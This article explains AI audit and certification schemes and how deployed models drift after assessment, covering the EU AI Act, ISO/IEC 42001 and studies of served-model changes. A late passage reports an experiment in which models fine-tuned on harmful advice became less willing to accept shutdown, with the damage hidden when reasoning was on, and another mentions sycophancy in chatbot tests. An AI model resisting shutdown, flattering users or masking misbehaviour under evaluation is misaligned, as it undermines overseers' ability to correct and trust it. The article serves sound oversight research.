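# AI auditing and certification schemes and how they handle change after deployment

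## What AI audits and certificates cover, and how deployed systems change

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, against stated criteria and reports a finding. Certification adds a formal statement by an independent body that the system or organisation meets a set of requirements, usually within a stated scope and for a stated period. Regulators, buyers and the public rely on both when they cannot inspect the software themselves. Both are based on an examination done at a particular time, either once or once a year. The software keeps running between examinations, while its owners retrain it, reconfigure it, connect it to different models and use it for new tasks.

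An audit result can go out of date even if the system's owners change nothing. In early 2020 the grocery-delivery company Instacart used a machine-learning model to predict whether an item would be in stock at a particular shop. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that in mid-March the model's accuracy, by the company's measure, fell from 93% to 61%. Instacart had trained the model on several weeks of records of whether its shoppers found each item, but people who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were suddenly emptying the shelves. Instacart's own account also cites supply-chain disruption and labour shortages, which made stock levels change faster than the model could track. The engineers cut the training data to ten days at most, scored items every hour instead of every three, and retuned the model's settings. By June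 accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

Instacart measured the 93% itself. An auditor who checked the model in February would have correctly reported a similar figure, but within weeks the report would have been badly wrong, even though nobody had changed the software.

### Who examines, who pays and who relies on the result

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the testing of ordinary goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary of the two main international standards bodies, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. It defines certification as a statement by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object. A provider that vouches for its own product makes only a declaration, even if it brings in a consultant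 who works under its control. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO itself does not certify anyone, and it points out that accreditation is not compulsory, so a careful buyer has to check the certifier as well as the certificate.

The glossary also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that something is plausibly fit for a future use. The distinction matters more for AI than for products such as bricks, because a deployed AI system can change, so an auditor's evidence from last month may not show a buyer how the system will behave next year.

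"Conformity assessment" in the ISO/IEC sense covers testing, inspection, certification and more. EU law uses the term more narrowly. In the EU's AI Act, it means the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. High-risk systems are those that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Depending on the type of system, the assessment is carried out by the provider or by a notified body, an outside organisation designated under EU law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the types of system that notified bodies may assess: biometric systems, and AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as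 medical devices. Hiring tools are not on the list, so companies that make CV-sorting software assess their own products.

The party being assessed usually pays any outside assessor. The amended Act makes the Commission responsible for assessing certain systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model, but the Commission hands the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Illinois has tried to reduce the resulting conflict of interest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large AI developer to hire an outside auditor every year, but the developer may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney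 general.

Most people who rely on an audit or certificate neither paid for it nor took part in the assessment. Customers consult assessments to reduce their own uncertainty (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025, *AI Impermanence*), but the provider is generally the first to know that a system has changed and may be the only one. Limited access adds to this problem. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort auditors by what they can see. A company's own staff can study the model and its training data, hired auditors work under controlled access, and outside researchers and users can only try inputs and look at outputs. These outsiders may well notice that the answers have got worse, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the cause is a new model, a new filter or a different group of users.

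### Three things an auditor can examine

The term "AI audit" can refer to an examination of any of three things.

AI audits and certificates can cover an organisation's management system, meaning its documented policies, roles and processes for handling AI risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for such systems, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. Certifiers follow different rules for management systems and products. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for products.

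Some audits and certificates cover a particular AI system, often a particular version of it. The AI Act's conformity assessments do this, as do the yearly bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools.

Audits can also cover a developer's compliance with a statute or with its own safety commitments. The Illinois law applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but requires audits only of those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, but does not have to find that any model is safe.

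What an audit examines determines which later changes can invalidate its findings. Suppose a company sells a CV-ranking tool that runs on a frontier developer's language model, and it replaces that model with the developer's newer one. If the company followed its own procedure for making changes, its ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate remains accurate. The bias audit of the tool is out of date, because its figures describe rankings produced with the old model. The compliance report on the developer still holds, provided the developer assessed the new model as its framework requires. If the company instead keeps the old model but dismisses everyone who worked on AI risk, the bias figures still hold, for a while at least, but the company no longer deserves its management certificate.

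A certificate for a management system lasts longer because it covers less of what an applicant would care about. That is a reasonable tradeoff as long as readers know which kind of certificate they are reading. A vendor that advertises "certified AI" because its management system is certified encourages readers to think, wrongly, that the certificate covers the AI system itself.

### How a deployed system changes

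Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, mostly engineers, auditors and researchers, and sorted the changes they described by cause. Some changes happen by accident, some come from updates, and some occur because the system is designed to learn. The interviews ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. They are good evidence about models that a company trains on its own data, but weaker evidence about products that use another company's language model. Those products can also change in several other ways.

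Retraining is the most familiar kind of change. Instacart's repair shows that retraining can improve a system and still make earlier test results out of date, because they describe a model no longer in use. The interviewees worried that fresh data could instead lower accuracy or introduce bias without anyone noticing. They reported that many organisations avoid retraining for this reason, so their models stay the same while the training data becomes outdated.

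When a company rents a model from a supplier, the supplier can replace it without the company doing anything. For example, if a recruitment assistant calls the model by name and the supplier reassigns that name to a newer model, the assistant changes at once. In experiments on language models served this way, behaviour has shifted even when the supplier announced no new model.

A system can also change while its underlying model stays the same. A bank might add a request for shorter answers to its chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The chatbot may then drop warnings that it gave during the audit. Loosening a content filter can have a similar effect. New tools can make mistakes more serious even if the chatbot's answers don't change. Once it can transfer money, for example, a mistake can result in a wrong payment. An auditor who tested only the underlying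 model would detect none of these changes.

A system that uses online learning is designed to update itself from the data it processes in operation, without a developer deciding when. One interviewee imagined a face-recognition system that keeps learning as it identifies a company's new employees. If most of them are white, it becomes better at recognising white people than people of colour. A certificate for such a system has no fixed version to refer to, and there may not be time to check the outputs between updates. According to Brecker and colleagues, the burden of reassessment is one of the main reasons companies avoid using these systems.

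A new use can stop an assessment from applying even when the system has not changed. The AI Act ties each assessment to an intended purpose, which the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) may use it for a different purpose. A diagnostic model that performed well in one region may also do poorly in another where different diseases are common. Interviewees said that such extensions frequently failed and that the companies had to roll them back.

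Finally, conditions can change around a system that stays the same, as they did at Instacart. The same thing happened at the property company Zillow, more slowly and at greater cost. Its house-buying algorithm overestimated house values because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market. Brecker and colleagues put the loss at $304 million, and Zillow closed the operation in November 2021. The researchers conclude that assessors should not grant a long period of validity merely because a system has not changed, and both cases support this conclusion.

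### Four responses, and the schemes that use them

Schemes for auditing and certifying AI can handle change after deployment in four ways. They can set fixed dates on which a certificate lapses or a new audit falls due, regardless of what has happened in between. They can name reassessment triggers, which are events, such as a model replacement, after which someone must repeat all or part of the assessment; the AI Act's trigger is a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. They can approve changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it authorises a medical device together with a list of modifications that the maker may introduce later. They can also check continuously, through post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how the system performs after release, or through continuous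 auditing, in which frequent automated checks can affect the system's certified status.

Each of these approaches would have handled Instacart's collapse in accuracy that spring differently. If the company had passed a yearly audit in February, the next would have been eleven months away when accuracy collapsed. A review triggered by software changes would have begun only when the engineers retrained the model to fix the problem. Advance approval could have let them retrain at once, but would not have alerted them to the need. A metric that Instacart already watched did alert them, though Brecker and colleagues suspect that the company still noticed too late.

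Instacart could learn whether a prediction was right the same day, when a shopper went to the shelf. Many deployers lack this advantage. An employer, for example, never learns how the candidates it rejected would have performed, so a continuous check on a hiring tool has to rely on indirect signs. Vadlamani and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty for audits after deployment, because the correct answers may arrive late or not at all. Cost is another difficulty. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed said that tools for continuous reassessment were expensive enough to make some uses of AI uneconomic.

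The main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What it examines | Binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A particular system, for its intended purpose | Yes | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | No, unless a contract demands it | Now |
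| New York City hiring-tool audits | A particular hiring tool | Yes | Now, yearly |
| US medical-device change plans | A device and the future changes its maker lists | Device rules yes; the plan is optional | Now, before the device goes on sale |
| Vehicle software-update rules | A type of vehicle and its maker's process for updates | Yes, in countries that have adopted them | Now |
| Continuous-auditing standards | A running system | No | Whenever an organisation adopts one |
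| Illinois frontier-developer audits | A large developer's compliance with the statute | Yes | From 1 January 2028, yearly |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls at six AI companies | No | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The last two rows are new. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, following California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly outside audit as the significant step beyond those two states' laws. The accord dates from the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadline for hiring the auditors is in December and that control standards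 and board reviews will follow in January.

The July amendment postponed the EU's high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that providers need were not ready. Under the amendment, a system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives providers of other systems a reason to avoid significant changes to existing designs.

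## How long an audit result stays true

An employer in New York City can rely on a bias audit of its hiring tool for up to a year. This rule makes sense only if the tool behaves much the same throughout that year as it did during the audit. When the tool uses a rented language model, the model's name is the only link between the audit report and the model now answering the tool's requests, and the model behind that name may have changed.

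*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the term "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit result accurately describes what the named model returns. Two kinds of change can end this period. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but serves it differently, for instance by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. A reader cannot tell from the audit report that either has happened.

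A bias can persist after the evidence for it has stopped describing the system. Suppose an auditor finds that a model offers men 10% more than women, and the provider then replaces it with a model that offers men 3% more. The bias has persisted, but the auditor's figure is now wrong. A regulator who only wanted to know whether the tool favours men still has the right answer, but only by luck, because nobody tested the new model.

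### The same audit a year later

Facchini told language models to act as an experienced venture capitalist, showed them a start-up pitch and asked whether they would invest and how many euros. The main pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, varied only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The 36 names were chosen to signal gender and one of six origins. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious one in each of their countries. Facchini ran every combination 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls to each model per pitch. The whole study took 248,400 calls to models from five providers, on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026.

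The first round included four models. By the second, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used to access it. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still responded to requests under its old name, which included the date of a fixed version.

Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts as a year earlier and compared nine effects: those of a prestigious university, of being a woman, of five origins relative to White American names, and of Chinese and British universities relative to American ones. Taken together, the nine effects had changed. If they hadn't, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 200 repetitions (p = 0.005).

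The prestigious-university effect fell from d = 0.47 in 2025 to d = 0.37 in 2026. The statistic d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from the prestigious universities about €17,000 more on average, and the typical spread of individual offers was about €36,000. In 2026 the gap was about €13,000. If the offers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen founder from a prestigious university would have received a higher offer than a randomly chosen founder from the other group about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

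That is a modest change, and an auditor who had reported only that GPT-4.1 favours prestigious universities would still have been right. Other findings changed more. In 2025 the model also favoured founders with French names (d = 0.30), but a year later that preference was gone, and the penalty for having studied in Britain rather than the United States had shrunk by 79%. How long an audit stays true therefore depends partly on how much the auditor claimed.

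The evidence for any one of these changes is weaker than for the overall pattern. If each of the 5,400 responses counts as a separate observation, the fall in the university effect is statistically significant. But the responses concern only 36 names, and the model treated some names better than others of the same gender and origin. When Facchini used names, not responses, as the unit of analysis and corrected for testing nine effects, none of the individual changes remained significant. Further tests ruled out a change as large as d = 0.20 in five of the nine effects, including the one for prestigious universities.

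Facchini repeated the test five weeks later to see how much GPT-4.1 varies over a short period. The university effect barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. But for women and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the five-week change was either roughly as large as the one-year change or more than half its size, so ordinary variation may explain the one-year changes for these groups. One repetition is too few to measure that variation properly.

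The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or put a different model behind the name, and an outsider could not tell which from the outputs. Facchini's software did not record which model answered in 2025, so the identification rests on the saved program that made the requests. Facchini also discloses forming the theory, and the hypotheses about change, after collecting the first two rounds of data. The results fit the theory, but it has not yet predicted a change in advance.

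### What the replacement models inherited

When a provider withdraws a model, companies using it usually move to the suggested replacement. Facchini therefore compared each of the four original models with a successor, and added an Anthropic model that had no predecessor in the study. The preference for prestigious universities appeared in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, with effect sizes from d = 0.17 to d = 0.88. In October Facchini tested six businesses, including a bookkeeping tool and a physiotherapy app, on six models, and the preference also appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from one OpenAI model.

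The overall pattern of effects differed between old and new models in all four pairs. In DeepSeek's pair, the clearest example of why this matters, the old model funded founders from prestigious universities about 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave them about €30,000 more when it funded them. The new model funded them about 33 points more often, but gave them only about €9,000 more when it did. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, when it had mostly moved to the decision about whom to fund.

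This was the only pair in which the change in the university effect remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. However, as with the Google and Mistral pairs, Facchini tested the old model in 2025 and the new one in 2026, and the old model might have drifted in the meantime. Only OpenAI's old and new models ran on the same day. The university gap in euros nearly doubled between those two models, but the increase was not significant after the correction.

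The choice of statistic can determine whether a gap appears to have grown or shrunk. Between Mistral's old model and its new one, the effect size d more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000. The effect size rose because the new model's offers varied much less. An auditor comparing old and new results needs to report both measures.

Results can shift a lot without a new model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 kept the same name between September and October 2026, but its gap between prestigious and other universities, at first about €37,000, grew by €34,000 in five weeks. That result passes the strict test, though with a single repetition Facchini cannot say whether it was a lasting change or noise.

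### Other measurements of change in served models

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved in March and June of that year. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites their finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and describes this as happening without any version change. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chen, Zaharia and Zou were openly comparing different versions. Their study is good evidence that a new version can invalidate an old audit result, but it provides little evidence about whether the behaviour of a single version changes over time.

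Language models give varying answers to the same question, so any such comparison needs a measure of how much an unchanged model differs from itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test, in which the researcher takes two samples from the same model and checks that the measured difference is close to zero. Kaplan credits the 2023 study with the nearest published equivalent, since it reported that the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Many later reports of drift include no comparable measure.

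Test results can appear to change dramatically within two months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5's behaviour in long conversations. In August 2025, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy outweighed helpful ones about tenfold, but by October the helpful ones dominated by a similar margin. Both sets of tests used the same model name, but OpenAI can point that name to a newer version, and different people ran the August tests, so the model, the testing or both may have changed.

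The other report concerns a model name that includes a date, which customers take to mean a fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 evaluated AI agents that adapt themselves. In May 2026 the researchers found a strong effect on the agents' preferences, but when they repeated the identical test in June, they found none in any of eight runs. They consider an unannounced update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation. Eight runs are enough to establish a difference this large, but not its cause. A fault in the testing software could also produce an effect of exactly zero every time, although the researchers checked their procedure and the model's name.

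Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors took a more systematic approach, monitoring 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve particular models) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted a change only when a day's average moved far outside its usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year.

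Companies varied widely around that average. The hosting company Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At 19 OpenAI endpoints, the researchers found none in almost seven years of combined observation. One of those endpoints served the same dated GPT-4o version that gave opposite results in 2026, though the monitoring ended in December 2025. In total, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The hosting company still decides how to run these models, so they may be less stable than customers might expect.

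In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect changes to a model using only its replies. They looked for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words, so that even a tiny change to the model affects which word it chooses. Checking 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model about twice the size.

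An auditor can't use either method to determine whether a bias figure still holds, because both are designed to react to any change, including harmless ones. At one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the way the host converted them into text appeared to have changed. But a mistake in running a model can matter a great deal. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. An audit during those weeks might have measured the effects of the faults rather than the model's normal behavior.

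### What providers promise

Facchini also examined what the five providers and Together AI tell their customers about such changes, classifying 43 passages from documentation, policies and contracts. Facchini was the only person who classified them, with help from a language model, so nobody has tested how closely a second reader would agree. But the notice periods are simple enough to compare.

| Provider or host | Minimum notice before retiring a standard model | What happened to the model audited in 2025 |
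|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, shutdown due 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice, retired 31 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None audited in 2025 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice, shut down 1 June 2026 |

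None of these notice periods covers a year. In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the promised notice, though two cases are too few to show how often providers give less notice than they promise. OpenAI lists three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but it gave GPT-5 and several other models the full six months. It also allows itself a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons.

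The promises also have little legal force. Facchini found them in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable, and all let the provider change or discontinue the service. A customer who dislikes a change can leave but cannot insist on keeping the old model. The analysis covers only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

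Some model names are aliases, which providers sometimes point to newer versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Customers can avoid aliases by choosing a fixed version, if the provider offers one. Of the nine providers scored in the paper, five documented fixed versions, and only two published a list of which version each alias currently stood for.

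Even a model name with a version number may come to point to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it declared the model deprecated and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini had audited the older model on 14 September, so the result applied to that name for just over three weeks. Customers who did not read Google's changelog would have seen their software work as usual. When Facchini tested the newer model in October, the effect of a prestigious university was d = 0.61, compared with 0.41 for the older model in September.

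According to Facchini, Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a fixed version will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. These exclusions can cover a change in which model answers a request, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended the model on 12 June, when the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Facchini reports that its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, were unchanged, but it had a new safety filter. When the filter blocks a request, another model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice, according to 9to5Google.

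This case fits awkwardly into Facchini's two categories. Adding a filter to an unchanged model is version drift, but the customer gets a different model whenever a request is blocked, which is closer to product drift. An auditor would have to find out how often the filter blocks the kind of request the customer makes. That rate can also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for another of the model's filters and retrained that filter to let more harmless biology questions through.

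Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets a customer verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code computed from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code. Customers may also be barred from running their own comparisons, because six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

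### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini combines these findings in a theory of "evidence anchoring". Under this theory, whether an audit can still serve as evidence depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The theory's four premises all concern cases where a whole class of models shares the property and an outside provider controls the model.

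*A property of the class persists when the model changes.* Facchini's example is the preference for prestigious universities, and the likely explanation is that providers train their models on similar text, which records similar human preferences. But nobody can tell from one audit whether a property belongs to the class. In 2025, GPT-4.1's preference for French names looked just as real as the university preference. Facchini chose the university effect because it was large and common to all the models, so it was an unusually good candidate for persistence. Biases that providers try to remove may behave differently.

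*Evidence about a model expires when that model changes, even if the measured property persists.* This is hard to dispute for retired and redirected models, because figures from the old model were never measurements of the new one. For a model that keeps its name, the support comes from GPT-4.1 and the wider monitoring, and it is less complete. A change in serving can leave the measured property unchanged, so the old figure may still be correct, but the auditor no longer has grounds for confidence in it until someone tests the model again.

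The contracts don't oblige a provider to announce that audit evidence has expired, but outsiders can sometimes tell. OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model and publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form. Outsiders can also detect many unannounced changes, and both monitoring methods described above cost less than a dollar a year per endpoint. The claim that nobody outside the provider can see the evidence expire is therefore too strong. Facchini's narrower claim, that neither the audit report nor the model's reply reveals the change, is much easier to defend, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is a good example of it.

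*The organisation that uses the model is therefore accountable for a model it does not control, and its evidence may describe a version no longer in use.* This claim about who bears the risk follows if the other three premises hold. A fund that used GPT-4.1 to screen start-ups could have done nothing wrong all year and still have given its regulator figures that no longer described the model. Facchini suggests auditing whole families of models, or requiring providers to give notice and disclose information so that users can tie repeat audits to model changes.

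The theory implies that the problem should largely disappear when the organisation holds the model itself. If the fund downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, its copy will stay the same even if the provider releases a successor or goes out of business. The fund decides when to replace the model, can record exactly which files it used, and can arrange a new audit before switching. Facchini concludes that a conventional audit works here. Renting the same open-weight model from a hosting company would not be enough, as the 34 suspected changes to such models show.

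Control does not make an audit result permanent, though. Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed on unrelated questions, such as whether they would accept being shut down. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share of the training advice grew, but with reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful.

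Kaplan caused this damage deliberately, in models far smaller than the leading ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. But companies often switch reasoning off to save time and money. A fund that did so after its audit would still have the same model files, but the auditor would have tested them in a setting the fund no longer used.

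## Certificates for an organisation's management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage decisions about its AI, such as a fund's decision to switch off its model's reasoning to save money. Before doing so, someone at the fund should ask whether the earlier test results will still apply. A certificate under the standard normally runs for three years, even if the organisation replaces all its models in that time.

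CEN, a European standards body, adopted ISO's 2023 text of the standard without modification in March 2026, and its members in 34 countries had until September to make it a national standard. Certification remains voluntary and is separate from the quality-management certificates that notified bodies issue under the AI Act.

### What the certificate attests

The certifier states that the organisation's management system for AI meets the standard's requirements within a scope that the organisation proposes. A software company could include its customer-service products and leave out its hiring tool, and a buyer of the hiring tool would have to read the certificate closely to notice.

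The organisation also decides most of what counts as good enough. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the standard, requires an organisation to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not supply them. An annex lists 38 controls, such as monitoring systems in operation and checking suppliers. The organisation may leave out a control if it records why in a "statement of applicability". The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on bias. Its guidance suggests, for example, that an organisation might adopt the F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, and then decide what score its system should reach.

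Two companies that sell CV-ranking tools could therefore hold the same certificate and tolerate very different results. One might investigate when men's and women's selection rates differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the other only when they differ by more than 10. An auditor can question how a company arrived at its limit, but the standard sets no figure for the auditor to enforce.

Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for certifying management systems of any kind. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from a US accreditation body, summarises them. Auditors must judge whether the management system is effective, partly by checking performance against the organisation's own targets. A company whose models kept missing those targets, and which did nothing about it, should not pass. The listed audit methods are interviews, observation and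 the review of documents and records. Auditors may use others, but they can satisfy the rules by reading the results of the company's bias test without repeating it. According to the slides, a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

Certifiers must stop their clients from claiming more than their certificates cover. PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which the Philippine accreditation body uses to examine certifiers, follows the rules clause by clause. A client may not refer to its certificate in a way that implies that the certifier has certified a product, service or process. A vendor that advertises "certified AI" because it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore probably breaking its agreement with its certifier, which can demand a correction or withdraw the certificate.

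### The three-year cycle

Since July 2025, certifiers of AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It adds requirements to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). BSI, the UK's national standards body, presents it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest in that argument because it also certifies companies, including KPMG Australia.

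The new standard mostly concerns the certifier's competence and independence. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certifiers, includes a rule that certifiers may not supply risk management or data-protection services to clients they audit. They may still teach public courses if they give only generic information. ISO's contents list shows about four pages on auditors' technical competence, fourteen on the length of audits, and little more than one on surveillance, recertification and special audits combined. The general rules therefore still determine most of what happens after a certificate is issued.

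Under those rules, a company's first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read its documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. They also check that it is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note to its clients, also includes the impact of the company's AI systems and its choice of controls in stage 1. In stage 2 the auditors visit the company to see whether it does what its documents describe and whether those practices work. The company must correct any serious failure, called a major nonconformity, before it can receive a certificate. If the certifier cannot confirm the correction within six months, it must repeat stage 2. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

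Suppose a certifier grants a company its certificate on 1 March 2027. The first surveillance audit must take place by 1 March 2028 and the second in the following year. Both are smaller than the original audit, and each covers the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its progress on earlier problems, its day-to-day control of operations and any changes. If the lead auditor is satisfied, the certifier can normally keep the certificate in force without a second review.

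The rules require a surveillance audit in every calendar year except one in which a recertification audit takes place. This wording can leave a year with no audit of either kind. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* considers one such case, in which a recertification audit slips from 1 December to 15 January.

Auditors carry out the recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. They review the whole management system and check whether it still works given changes inside and outside the company. If the company, its management system or the law has changed significantly, they may also need to repeat stage 1. A company that misses the expiry date loses its certificate, but has six months to finish the outstanding work and get it back. After that it must go through at least stage 2 again.

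Certifiers can also carry out special audits at any point in the cycle. Some follow a request to extend the certificate to new activities. Others take place at short notice or unannounced, because of a complaint, a change at the company or an earlier suspension. A certifier must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow audits as often as required. The company can also ask for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the problem remains, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the part of the business that does not meet the requirements.

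### Which changes the company must report

A certifier can respond to a change only if it hears about it. Its contract must oblige the company to report, without delay, anything that may affect the management system's ability to keep meeting the standard. PAB's checklist gives the examples from ISO/IEC 17021-1:

- the company's legal status or ownership
- its organisation and management, including key technical staff
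- its address and sites
- the scope of operations under the management system
- major changes to the management system and its processes.

The listed examples of changes to report do not include a new AI model. The list is not exhaustive, but the test concerns the management system, so a company that changes models under an unchanged procedure can reasonably argue that it has nothing to report. ISO/IEC 42006 could add to the list, but probably not much, because its clause on the exchange of information shares a page with the rules on certificates, marks and confidentiality.

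The company therefore decides whether a change is worth reporting, and the certifier then decides whether it warrants an extra audit. The certifier may also learn of a change through complaints about the companies it certifies, which it must have a process for handling. If a recruiter complains that a tool's rankings have suddenly become erratic, the certifier has to consider whether the vendor's management system is working. This works only if customers notice the problem and know whom to tell.

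### What the company must do itself

ISO/IEC 42001 puts most of the responsibility for change on the company. The company must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and limit any harm. It must also control the outside products and services its management system depends on, which would include a rented language model.

The standard requires two kinds of assessment. A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong for the organisation, individuals and society, and compares those risks with the organisation's own criteria. An impact assessment examines a system's consequences for people, including those of foreseeable misuse. The organisation must carry out a risk assessment "at planned intervals" or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". The same requirement applies to impact assessments, except that the wording for significant changes is "are proposed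 to occur".

This difference matters when a supplier replaces a model without telling its customers. Nobody at the customer proposed the change, so on a literal reading the change calls for a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment. The drafters may not have intended this distinction. A careful company would do both assessments, but it has to notice the change before it can do either.

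The company also has to judge which changes are significant. The standard's guidance suggests looking at the system's purpose and context, the complexity of the technology, the degree of automation and the sensitivity of the data. A newer language model that ranks the same CVs for the same recruiters may look much like the old one on all these points, even though it ranks them differently.

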